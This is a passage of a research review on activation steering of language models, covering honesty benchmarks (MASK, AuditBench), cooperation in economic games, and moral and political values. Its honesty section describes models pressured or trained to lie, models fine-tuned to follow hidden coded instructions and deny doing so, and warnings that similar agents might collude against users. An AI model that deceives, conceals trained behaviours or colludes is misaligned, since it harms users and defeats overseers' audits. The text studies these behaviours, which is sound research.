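**MASK** mainly measures sincerity. It checks whether the model's answer under pressure to lie conflicts with what the model says it believes when asked without that pressure. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six kinds of test. In one, the system prompt privately gives the model a fact and encourages it to tell the user something else. Others ask the model to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or stand by an earlier lie.

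The gains in Llama were largest on well-known facts and facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller on statistics. Cases where the prompt encourages the model to hide a private fact are very similar to the scenarios used to build the vector, so the overall result mixes near and more distant transfer. Fixed addition scored 77.1%. In Qwen, all three methods raised the score from 63.2% without steering to between 76.0% and 78.8%.

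In the game Among Us, a few impostors lie to the other players, the crewmates, in group discussions to avoid being identified. Herbster and colleagues steered only the two impostors. The crewmates won more often, as expected if steering had made the impostors more honest.

But impostors also lose if they play badly. The researchers argue that target steering and mirroring don't measurably reduce ability, so the change must reflect honesty. However, their MMLU results show that target steering did measurably reduce Llama's ability. Mirroring's 80% is therefore better evidence of honesty than target steering's 95%. The crewmates also won more often in Qwen, where target steering hardly affected ability.

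Even so, a win rate is an indirect measure of honesty. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) found that impostors in 1,100 games between language models mostly equivocated instead of lying outright, and that deception rarely helped them win. If the same holds for Llama, losing the ability to lie wouldn't explain why the impostors' win rate fell from 51% to 5%, although openly confessing might. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares the MASK scores of 12 models with their win rates as impostors in a related game, but doesn't claim that one reliably predicts the other. Counting false statements and confessions in the discussions would test honesty more directly.

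**AuditBench** tests whether an investigator, another AI agent, can identify a hidden behaviour that a model has been trained to deny. One of the investigator's tools lets it question a steered copy of the model. With AuditBench's original honesty vector, investigators succeeded only 35 to 39% of the time, slightly less often than with no steering. The new vector roughly doubled their success rate.

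This result is the best evidence that the vector does more than cancel an instruction, because the concealment came from training rather than the prompt. Herbster and colleagues at one point call the score a confession rate, but it measures what the investigator worked out, so steering might have helped either by making the model confess or by making the behaviour easier to notice.

**The fourth test** used a Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. This narrow training made the model broadly misaligned, meaning it gave harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Its share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and its MASK score fell by about 10 points. Steering it with the vector from the original model raised its MASK score well above that of the unsteered original.

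The same steering made the model more honest by MASK's measure, but it reduced misaligned answers, meaning harmful or hostile ones, only to 24.2% with the target method and 20.8% with mirroring. Herbster and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. That may be too strong, since a vector can keep working after the best direction has moved a little. They ran this test and AuditBench only on Llama.

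### Evidence that steering is weak

Earlier results were much less favourable. In November 2025, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic compared methods on 32 models that were dishonest in different ways. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, reports that fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and that adding prompts raised it to 65%. Steering vectors did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues report that steering cut dishonest answers on MASK by 15% in Wang's study, compared with 60% in their own.

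Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, who created the Among Us test, had found that steering had no effect on it. Herbster's paper mentions this only briefly and doesn't compare the two studies' vectors and settings, so it is unclear why the results differ.

Four things could explain the gap between Wang's results and Herbster's:

Selective steering is probably not the main reason, because fixed addition, the ordinary method, scored 77.1% on MASK in Llama, higher than mirroring and only four points below target steering.

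The difference in contrast data is a more likely explanation. Wang and colleagues built their vector from a single pair of replies by a model told to be deceptive, one admitting its intent and the other denying it. Herbster's vector came from 50 concrete failures and the target model's own replies.

Adding more pairs may not be enough. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) compared Wang's single-pair vector with one built from 306 pairs and found that they performed about equally well. In the larger dataset, the user asks for either accurate or false information, but the assistant replies with the same true statement either way. None of these replies requires the model to admit anything, so the resulting vector may capture little about disclosure.

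The choice of layer also matters. Casademunt and colleagues tried only the layers halfway and three quarters of the way through each model. Herbster's best layer for honesty was about a third of the way through Llama but halfway through Qwen. A poor choice of layer could therefore explain some weak results, but perhaps not all.

**The models and measures** also differ. An average over 32 models includes kinds of dishonesty that Herbster and colleagues never tested.

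Herbster and colleagues attribute their results to the contrast data and the search for the best layer, but no experiment has varied these one at a time. Their AuditBench comparison comes closest because it used the same models as the original benchmark, but the vector and the way of applying it were new. They also don't report scores for prompting or fine-tuning on their tests. Their results are good evidence against the claim that steering affects honesty only weakly, but they don't show whether fine-tuning works better.

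### Are the fine-tuning results reliable?

The high scores for fine-tuning may be misleading. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B to follow coded instructions hidden in a user's message, such as "express yourself in Polish", and to deny doing so. The model followed the hidden instruction 81% of the time and admitted it less than 1% of the time.

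They then fine-tuned it to admit factual errors, using a method from *Spilling the Beans* (2025). Confessions rose to 59%, but the model followed the hidden instruction only 8% of the time, so most of its confessions were false. Training on data from Wang's study had much the same effect. The model followed the instruction 13% of the time and confessed on 52% of prompts that contained no hidden instruction.

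Training on even 500 ordinary chat examples erased most of the hidden behaviour. Basani and colleagues therefore warn that Wang's fine-tuning results may be inflated, because Wang and colleagues did not report whether their models still followed the hidden instructions afterwards.

Steering still did poorly in a preliminary test on the same kind of model, where a vector for honesty produced no genuine confessions and up to 12% false ones. That is hard to reconcile with Herbster's success on AuditBench, though Basani and colleagues explored steering only briefly. A false confession would also be unlikely to help an AuditBench investigator, who has to identify a particular hidden behaviour.

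### Later tests

Casademunt and colleagues avoided artificial lies by using Chinese models that developers had trained to censor political subjects. These models often give false answers about the Tiananmen Square protests, for example, but sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge. The researchers asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about censored subjects and counted how many known facts each answer mentioned or contradicted.

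Nearly every method improved on the unaltered models, but steering was not among the three most reliable, which were fine-tuning on general honesty data, adding examples of truthful answers to the prompt, and having the model continue plain text instead of replying as an assistant. In the smaller model, fine-tuning raised the share of facts recovered over ten answers from 26% to 73%.

Filling the prompt with answers to random chat requests also made the models noticeably more truthful, so part of the benefit had little to do with honesty. The models' censorship training may work less well in long conversations. A steering vector could similarly raise an honesty score by disrupting whatever makes the model conceal things.

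Glover's *Caught and Corrected* reports a more positive result. He built a difference-of-means vector from cases in which a model had deceived someone without being told to, for example as a sales assistant selling a defective product. Adding the vector overrode an explicit instruction to keep lying. The result fits the idea that realistic contrast data makes a better vector, but it comes from a company blog and deserves less weight than one that other researchers have reproduced.

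### Honesty about ignorance

In Herbster's scenarios, the model always has the fact it is supposed to disclose, because the prompt states it. MASK likewise measures whether a model's statements contradict something it believes or has been told. Neither tests whether a steered model will say "I don't know" when it has no answer.

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) uses MASK to measure lying under pressure and a separate set of questions to measure admitting ignorance. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* likewise treats hallucination as a separate trait.

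Improvement in one kind of honesty may not carry over to another. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning. This usually affected their other behaviour in almost the same way as training on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted the models' knowledge led to little dishonesty elsewhere. These results are evidence against a single honesty trait that covers everything from factual errors to deception.

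*Spilling the Beans*, by contrast, reports that a model trained on just 770 examples of admitting factual mistakes also confessed to hidden objectives, although the training didn't stop it from pursuing them. This transfer depends heavily on where the mistakes in the examples come from. The researchers had supplied the wrong answers that the model had to admit to. In *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, another team used the model's own mistakes instead. The effect on concealment and hidden objectives was much weaker, and the team couldn't explain why.

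A vector built from confessions might make a model less accurate about itself. Every honest reply in Herbster's training data admits a failure that really happened, so the vector may favour admitting fault whether or not there was one. The 112 scenarios would test this if they also included cases in which the user falsely accuses the model of a failure, and questions about made-up people and products, where the only honest answer is that the model doesn't know.

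## Steering towards cooperation and generosity

Cooperation and generosity are easier to score than honesty because researchers don't have to establish what the model believes. They can use economists' games, in which every choice is a sum of money or a yes or no.

### The games

In the **ultimatum game**, the first player proposes how to split 100 dollars with a second player. Unlike the recipient in the dictator game, the second player can reject the offer, in which case both get nothing. Even a selfish proposer therefore has a reason to offer something.

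In the **trust game**, the first player sends the second any part of 100 dollars. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Sending more creates more to share, but the second player doesn't have to return any of it.

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A common set of payoffs is:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
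|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 points each | 0 for you, 5 for them |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for them | 1 point each |

Defecting earns a player more in a single round whatever the other player does, but two defectors each earn less than two cooperators. Over repeated rounds, cooperating can earn more because the other player can retaliate against defection.

The **public goods game** extends this to a group. Players put tokens into a pool, and the experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among the players. With seven players and a multiplier of 1.6, a player who contributes one token gets back only 0.23 tokens (1.6 ÷ 7), though the group gains 0.6. A free rider contributes little and still takes an equal share.

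### What unsteered models do

Behaviour varies a great deal between models and games. Zhang and colleagues report that the Llama model that gave away nearly half its money in the dictator game sent only 16.4% in the trust game. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* by Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), every model except GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, defected almost every time in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

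*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared conventional models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Seven agents running on the same model played a public goods game for 15 rounds, and each received 20 new tokens per round. They could join a group whose members paid to reward or punish each other, or a group without rewards or punishments. The prompt gave them no goal. In the table, a free rider is an agent that contributed five tokens or fewer.

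| Model | Type | Average contribution | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Conventional | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Conventional | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Conventional | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Conventional | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
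| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

People in an earlier experiment with a similar design contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They mostly punished free riders, whereas the models tended to reward contributors.

The reasoning models clearly contributed less, but more reasoning did not always mean less cooperation. o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort rose, although the researchers ran the highest setting only once.

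Some of the conventional models' cooperation may come from misreading the incentives rather than from generosity. Llama wrote that contributing all 20 tokens would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. That is wrong unless the other players respond, because each token returns only 0.23 to its contributor. Llama's explanation also mentioned influencing how others would reward it, so its reasoning had some basis. o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct if nobody can punish it.

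### An altruism vector in six games

Sun and Zhang tested whether a vector for altruism changes what a model does with money. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charitable giving, helping coworkers and volunteering. Qwen 2.5-7B answered them with instructions to favour either other people or itself, and the researchers built the vector from the difference, as in the persona vectors pipeline. They then added it at layer 20 of 28 while the model played six games with no instruction about altruism.

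Four of the games were the dictator game, the trust game, the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma. In the fifth, two players decide how many fish to take from a lake, and the stock collapses if they take more than 100 in total. In the sixth, the apology game, the model has caused the other player to lose 100 dollars and decides how much of its own 100 dollars to pay in compensation. The model gave a decision and a short justification each time. GPT-4.1-mini extracted the decision and rated the response for altruism from 0 to 100.

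In the dictator game, the unsteered model gave 15 dollars on average. At a steering strength of 3, it gave 55, more than an equal split. Offers also rose in the ultimatum and apology games, and the model cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma.

Steering also changed how the model justified its choices. In the dictator game, it used the word "kind" 0.02 times per response without steering and 1.1 times at a strength of 3. At a strength of −3, it used "utility" 1.5 times per response, up from 0.2.

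The text deteriorated at the extremes of the range, which ran from −5 to 5. The model made grandiose statements, switched between English and Chinese, and sometimes chose an amount that contradicted its own reasoning. Most of the analysis therefore stays between −3 and 3.

### Kind words without kind choices

In the apology game, the altruism rating tripled between steering strengths of 0 and 5, but the offer rose by only half. The comparison is slightly unfair because offers are capped at $100, so an offer could triple only if it started at $33 or less. A strength of 5 is also in the range where the text deteriorates.

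Forgiveness is a clearer case. Sun and Zhang built a second vector from responses about giving second chances and restoring trust, and tested it in eight situations where someone had behaved badly. In one, the other player had kept all the money in an earlier trust game. In another, the other player had taken $15 too much from a shared pool, and the model could pay $5 to make them lose $15.

The judge rated the text as more forgiving when the vector was applied. But the model's choices became less forgiving as the steering strength increased in the trust games, the punishment game and a game about choosing a partner. In the trust games, the steered model wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and sent a cautious sum of around 30 dollars. The unsteered model more often sympathised with the other player's difficulties and considered the possible gains from investing.

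It's debatable whether sending 30 dollars to someone who has cheated you is unforgiving, since a person might forgive a debt and still lend less next time. The instructions used to build the vector also encouraged the model to talk about reconciliation and rebuilding relationships, so the vector may have captured the vocabulary of counselling. Either way, a developer who judged this vector by the text the model produced would have thought it was working as intended.

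### Steering towards and away from altruism

Subtracting the altruism vector was much less effective than adding it. The model became slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but at more negative strengths its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again.

Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions, so moving away from one doesn't lead to the other. Their results with prompts fit this idea. Compared with no instruction, instructions to be altruistic raised both the judge's ratings and the projections onto the vector, but instructions to be self-interested barely changed either.

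There are simpler explanations. A model that gives 15 dollars can give up to 85 more but at most 15 less. The "selfish" responses may also have been close to the model's ordinary ones, in which case subtracting the vector need not make it more selfish. The rebound at strong negative settings may reflect incoherent output, since a model that picked sums at random would give about 50 dollars on average, which could be mistaken for generosity when the baseline is 15.

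Zhang and colleagues steered in both directions, even in games other than the dictator game they used to build their vector. In the trust game, the Llama model's average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% when they added the vector and fell to 2.8% when they subtracted it. The 16.4% baseline was about as low as Qwen's in the dictator game, so a low baseline doesn't prevent steering downwards. One likely reason for the difference is that the selfish prompt used to build their vector had more than halved what Llama gave, so the contrast included behaviour that was more selfish than usual.

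The vector also changed behaviour in the ultimatum game, the public goods game and versions of the dictator game in which the experimenter multiplied the gift by 0.25 or 4. In the ultimatum game, adding the vector raised both the offers the model made and the lowest offer it would accept. The higher minimum looks more like fairness than generosity, since a purely generous player would accept a small share rather than leave both players with nothing. Many of the internal features behind the vector also favoured words such as "split" and "equal".

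### Personality scores in the prompt

In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) steered GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the prompt. The models played the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, in 100 games of ten rounds against each of five simple programs. One program always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. Tit-for-tat began by cooperating and then copied the model's previous move. The last program cooperated until the model defected once, then defected for the rest of the game.

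The prompt listed the model's Big Five traits with a score from 1 to 5 for each. This is explicit steering, but it is less explicit than an order because the personality description includes no instruction to cooperate.

The researchers first told each model its own scores from a questionnaire, which made all three more cooperative. The models had rated themselves as agreeable, at about 4.2 or 4.3 compared with 3.7 for people. The prompt probably acted as a hint about how to behave, because repeating the scores should have changed little if they described how the models already played.

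They then changed one trait at a time to 1 or 5. Agreeableness had the largest effect in every model. With agreeableness set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent. Setting it to 5 raised cooperation, but the models' original agreeableness scores and cooperation rates had less room to rise than to fall.

Sakai and colleagues argue that the models did more than match "agreeable" with "cooperate", because they still adjusted their choices to the opponent. This holds for high agreeableness, but with an agreeableness score of 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected every time, even against tit-for-tat, where constant defection earns 14 points over ten rounds and constant cooperation earns 30. The models seem to have been playing the part of a disagreeable person even when it earned them fewer points.

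Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) tested an even more explicit prompt in *When artificial minds negotiate*, a study of the ultimatum game, with mixed results. They told each of 17 open models how selfish it was on a five-point scale and described each level in words. The top level included the sentence "You ruthlessly pursue your own interests, often at the expense of others." The proposer had 40 euros and could offer either an equal split or 8 euros.

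As selfishness rose from the lowest level to the highest, the share of fair offers fell from 91% to 17%. Selfishness had no consistent effect on whether the models accepted an offer of 8 euros. They accepted 69% of the time at the lowest level, 92% in the middle and 75% at the highest. Their justifications still changed steadily, with far fewer mentions of fairness and more of gain.

Ferraz and colleagues conclude that a trait affects behaviour less when the payoffs are clear, and they are very clear in a choice between 8 euros and nothing. Accepting is also a poor test of selfishness, because a selfish player would accept for the money and a kind one might accept to avoid leaving the proposer with nothing. Making the same choice but justifying it differently may therefore be consistent with the trait.

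### Telling a model that the other player is similar

A prompt can also produce cooperation without suggesting any trait. Before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, Kundu and colleagues told each model how similar the other player was to it, as a score from 0 to 100%. They didn't ask for cooperation or describe either player's character in the prompt.

Six of the nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at a similarity of 0% and always cooperated by 60 to 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80%, then went back to defecting at higher scores. GPT-4o chose roughly at random at every level. Each figure comes from only ten answers, so a rate of 70% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

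The models' written reasoning suggests that similarity didn't make them kinder. They mostly argued from their own interest and rarely mentioned the total payoff for both players. If the other player will probably choose as I do, the argument goes, then cooperating probably leads to mutual cooperation. With the payoffs above, suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability $p$ and the opposite choice otherwise. The expected payoffs are

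$$\text{cooperate: } 3p \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 4p$$

and cooperating is better when $p$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. More often, the models assumed that a player who didn't copy them would defect. The threshold is then lower.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. A player's choice is evidence about what a similar player will choose, but it doesn't cause that choice. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as fixed, which makes defecting better at any level of similarity.

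The models also gave too little weight to where the score came from. They cooperated about as much whether the prompt attributed it to personality questions or to a difficult academic exam. Although the prompt encouraged them to consider whether the source was relevant, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B discounted scores based on random coin tosses or die rolls, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score was 100%. An opponent could exploit this by making up a score. Kundu and colleagues also warn that similar agents might cooperate with each other against their users.

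The effect was much weaker in a public goods game with more than two players. Some models also cooperated less when the prompt described differences between the players instead of similarities. Telling a model that its partner is similar is therefore a poor substitute for a cooperative disposition, which should lead the model to cooperate even with a partner very different from itself.

### The cost of cooperating with everyone

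A model that always cooperates is easy to exploit. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) measured this in a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*. They built vectors from bare statements that the model's personality was "100%" or "0%" a given Big Five trait, and added them while the model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each player got one year in prison if both cooperated and three if both defected. If only one defected, the defector went free and the cooperator got five years.

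The unsteered model typically never cooperated with an opponent that always defected. With the agreeableness vector, it cooperated 44% of the time. At that rate, it would serve about 39 years in prison over ten rounds, compared with 30 if it always defected. Against an opponent that chose at random, its retaliation rate fell from 100% to 25%.

Agreeableness also had benefits. When players could announce their moves in advance, the unsteered model typically lied about its move 70% of the time, while the agreeable one lied 10% of the time or less. Two agreeable players together served 60% fewer years than two unsteered ones. But agreeable players tended to do worst relative to their partners.

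Sakai and colleagues found the same problem with prompts, though it was smaller in the newest model. When given its own personality scores, GPT-4o cooperated more with the program that always defected and the one that chose at random, and earned fewer points. GPT-5 became more cooperative mainly with partners that cooperated in return. Without a personality prompt, it often cooperated until the last round and then defected, which earns 32 points against tit-for-tat, compared with 30 for cooperating in every round. With the prompt, it cooperated with these partners almost every time, which only slightly lowered its score.

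A developer who wants a cooperative agent should therefore test it against opponents who exploit it, as well as measure how often it cooperates overall. Steering what the agent expects of others separately from how it behaves may also help. Sun and Zhang built vectors for expecting altruism and forgiveness from other people, then asked the model to predict what the other player would do. These vectors changed its predictions more, and more reliably in the intended direction, than the vectors for its own altruism and forgiveness. The two kinds were partly distinct, so it may be possible to make an agent generous but wary of strangers. The experiment measured only predictions, and nobody has yet shown that this combination protects an agent from exploitation.

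### Why altruism vectors changed choices

The altruism vector more than tripled the amount Qwen gave away, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues found that vectors built from descriptions of risk-takers barely changed gambling choices. Model size can't explain the difference, because both studies used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The extraction method doesn't fully explain it either, since one of the risk vectors followed the persona vectors approach.

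A more likely reason is that the altruism data was closer to the task. A dilemma about giving to charity is already a choice about who should get the money, so the dictator game is almost another example of the same kind. The descriptions of risk-takers, by contrast, never mentioned the card or balloon games. But the agreeableness vector in Ong and colleagues' study came from bare trait statements and still changed choices, so closeness to the task can't be the whole explanation.

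Wording may explain some of the rest. One option in the prisoner's dilemma is called "cooperate", a word closely associated with agreeableness, and the dictator game prompt asks how many dollars the model will "give". The vectors may have made these words, or larger numbers, more likely. Sun and Zhang report average sums only for the three games in which a more generous choice is a larger number, and Zhang and colleagues' results have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues did check that their vector barely changed the answers to three numerical puzzles, but a bias towards large numbers would affect a puzzle with one right answer less than a free choice.

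The answer formats also differed. In the altruism study, Qwen wrote a justification along with its decision, and the Mistral model reasoned step by step before choosing. In the risk study, the models wrote nothing through which the trait could have influenced the choice. Sun and Zhang also report no random-direction control, whereas the risk study had one. Random disturbance seems unlikely to explain a rise of 40 dollars, but it could explain some of the smaller effects.

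Asking the same model how many dollars it will keep would test the wording explanation most directly. Without steering, it should keep about 85. At a strength of 3, the answer should fall to about 45 if the vector makes the model more generous, but stay at 85 or rise if the vector only favours larger numbers. The fishing game is a similar check, because restraint there means choosing a smaller number.

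Testing the other explanations would require building both kinds of vector for both traits in one model. Researchers could build a risk vector from 50 dilemmas about risk, such as whether to leave a secure job, using the same method as for the altruism vector. They could also build an altruism vector from descriptions of generous people that mention no decision. They would then test all four vectors in gambling and giving games, with and without written reasoning, and compare them with random vectors of the same length. If the dilemmas explain the difference, the new risk vector should change how many cards the model turns over, and the new altruism vector should barely change how much it gives. If written reasoning explains it, the original risk vectors should start to work when the model reasons in writing before it bets.

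## Steering moral, political and cultural values

Few people object to a more honest or generous model, but people disagree about how much weight to give tradition, authority or equality. To steer such values, researchers need a classification that doesn't assume some are better than others, and they mostly use one of three.

### Dividing values into parts

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic human values in a circle. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) describes the circle as two axes with opposing ends:

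| One end | Opposite end |
|---|---|
| Openness to change: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation: security, conformity, tradition |
| Self-transcendence: universalism, benevolence | Self-enhancement: power, achievement |

Benevolence is concern for the people close to you, and universalism extends that concern to everyone and to nature. Neighbouring values tend to go together, so someone who prizes achievement will often prize power too. Opposite values conflict, as when a risky job abroad offers stimulation but less security. Later versions split the ten values into 19 or 20.

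Moral foundations theory divides moral judgement into concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Care and fairness centre on individuals, while the other three bind groups together (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*). In people, the binding concerns are associated with conservatism.

The simplest scheme for political values is a left-right scale. Political scientists calculate one such score, DW-NOMINATE, from US lawmakers' voting records. It runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single axis can mix up distinct political concepts. A model steered to the right might come to favour lower taxes, stricter religious observance or both.

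### Vectors for basic values and moral foundations

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, built a vector for each of Schwartz's ten values, mainly in Llama-2-7b-chat. They had GPT-4o write a text that showed the value, then rewrite it so that the characters acted on the opposite value in the same setting. The vector is the direction a classifier used to separate the two sets of texts, and a hundred pairs were enough to build it. They used pairs because, when they just asked GPT-4o for texts about security, many of the results were about digital or financial security, and a vector built from them would have captured those topics.

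The ConVA method first uses a separate model to check whether a prompt concerns values. If it does, ConVA applies a floor like the one in activation capping, set where the classifier reaches a chosen level of confidence that the value is present.

The test used 100 open questions for each value, and three people rated a sample of the answers. They judged that 79 to 87% of ConVA's answers put the value first, compared with 47 to 52% for an ordinary difference of means and 30 to 43% for prompting the model to role-play someone with the value. They found at least 99% of ConVA's answers fluent, compared with about 86% for the difference of means.

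On four MMLU subjects, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 45.5% with the gate and to 27.2% without it, barely better than guessing. The gate protects the model's general ability by leaving the steering off, so we can infer little from the small loss about how well the model reasons when the steering is on. The four subjects were meant to be unrelated to values, but one was business ethics.

Yu and colleagues steered the five moral foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They computed the vector for each foundation as a difference of mean activations, using about 200 short scenarios. They then tested the vectors on a moral questionnaire at strengths of up to 20% of the typical activation length. The score changed almost linearly with strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. MMLU accuracy fell by at most 2.25 points in the 11 models they checked.

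The regularity is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose the layer for each combination by looking for a straight-line response on the same questionnaire. The shifts also seem small. At the strongest setting, the reported slopes imply a change of about 0.3 points on a five-point scale in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.5 in the Mistral model. The questionnaire also measures the models' self-reports rather than their moral choices.

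### Moving a model left or right

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three 7-billion-parameter chat models to speak as each of 552 US politicians. They then trained probes to predict the politicians' DW-NOMINATE scores from individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that use information from other tokens. In each model, the best probe's predictions correlated at about 0.85 with the real scores. The same probes also predicted the slant of news outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, which suggests that they detect something more general than memorised scores.

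Kim and colleagues steered the models by adding the probe directions to the most predictive heads while the models wrote about nine political issues. GPT-4o rated the slant of 1,134 essays on a seven-point scale, and its ratings agreed closely with those of a politically balanced group of people. When at least 64 heads were steered, the correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.61 in Llama-2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion, and least on free speech and trust in science. At strengths above 30 in either direction, the text became incoherent.

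In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) found a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. A probe at layer 18 scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the difference of means. Tam then steered the model as it completed 150 political prompts. Given "Medicare for All would", the model called the policy "more equitable and effective" when steered left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right.

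The second answer included a quotation attributed to a real Republican congressman. Steered answers repeatedly attributed statements to real people, and Tam could not trace these statements to anything those people had said. The steering also affected answers to questions that were not openly political. Asked for good places to move to, the model suggested Austin and Portland when steered left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right. Its answers about home energy hardly changed.

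Tam gives examples but no counts, so it's unclear how often any of this happened. In some examples, the output opposed the steering. When Tam steered the model to the right on repealing Obamacare, it cited three medical charities that opposed repeal. The model also invented a newspaper byline when Tam removed the partisan direction instead of adding to it, so some of the fabrication may come from disturbing the model rather than from partisanship. Steering with a random direction as a control would help to separate these two causes.

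### When the prompt gives only a background

A prompt can also supply a background, such as a nationality or an occupation, and leave the model to infer the values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, compared background cues with methods that use a person's actual values. They selected 152 people with widely differing values from 959 Americans who had completed value questionnaires. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then advised each of them on dilemmas in which values conflicted.

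A judge model rated which values each answer expressed, and the researchers calculated how well the resulting ranking matched the person's own. The targeted methods in the table used only two values per dilemma, chosen for their relevance to the dilemma and their importance to the person.

| What the model received | Match with the person's values (correlation) | Logical quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
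| Nothing about the person | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Two values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Two steering vectors | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Two steering vectors and the prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Two fine-tuned adapters and the prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

The background cues barely helped, even though they included political affiliation. They did no better in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where the match rose only from 0.064 to 0.067. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not test nationality or occupation, which might reveal more.

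Judge models may rate the gains from the other methods as larger than human readers would. When people rated answers written with two values in the prompt, they scored those values only 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale than in ordinary answers. Power and achievement were the hardest values to bring out with any method, and Jin and colleagues also had trouble with power. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the models' cautious, considerate defaults.

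Background cues produce stereotypes because they lead the model to portray a group's typical member, even though people in the group differ. Suppose 60% of nurses rank benevolence above achievement and 40% do the reverse. A model that always ranks benevolence higher when simulating a nurse is wrong about 40% of them, and a survey of a thousand such simulated nurses would show no disagreement.

*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) treats models as having implicitly learned how demographic details relate to likely beliefs, and uses this to reconstruct election results. But it cites evidence that models align best with liberal, well-educated, high-income people, and that they misrepresent under-represented groups even when the prompt describes them. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' answers varied too little. They also warn that training mostly on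 English text can skew a model towards the values of rich Western democracies, perhaps even when it is used in another language. A prompt that mentions a nationality may therefore lead the model to reproduce what outsiders write about a culture instead of what its members think.

### Does raising one value lower its opposite?

Schwartz's circle of values places power opposite universalism and next to achievement. If a model's values were organised this way, steering it towards power should make it value universalism less and achievement more. In *Value Portrait* (2025), steering GPT-4o towards power lowered its universalism score by 1.10 and raised its achievement score by 0.49. Several other pairs of values also behaved as the circle predicts. The steering presumably came from prompts, since OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights. These results may therefore arise simply because a model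 told to value power plays a familiar type of character who is ruthless in every respect.

Vectors offer a test that depends less on role-play. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, built vectors for 20 values from about 26,000 examples. Each example paired an answer that expressed a value with a neutral one, so the data did not directly set any value against its opposite. With 20 values on the circle, each step is 18 degrees, and the expected similarity between two vectors $k$ steps apart is

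$$T = \cos(18^\circ \times k)$$

This gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

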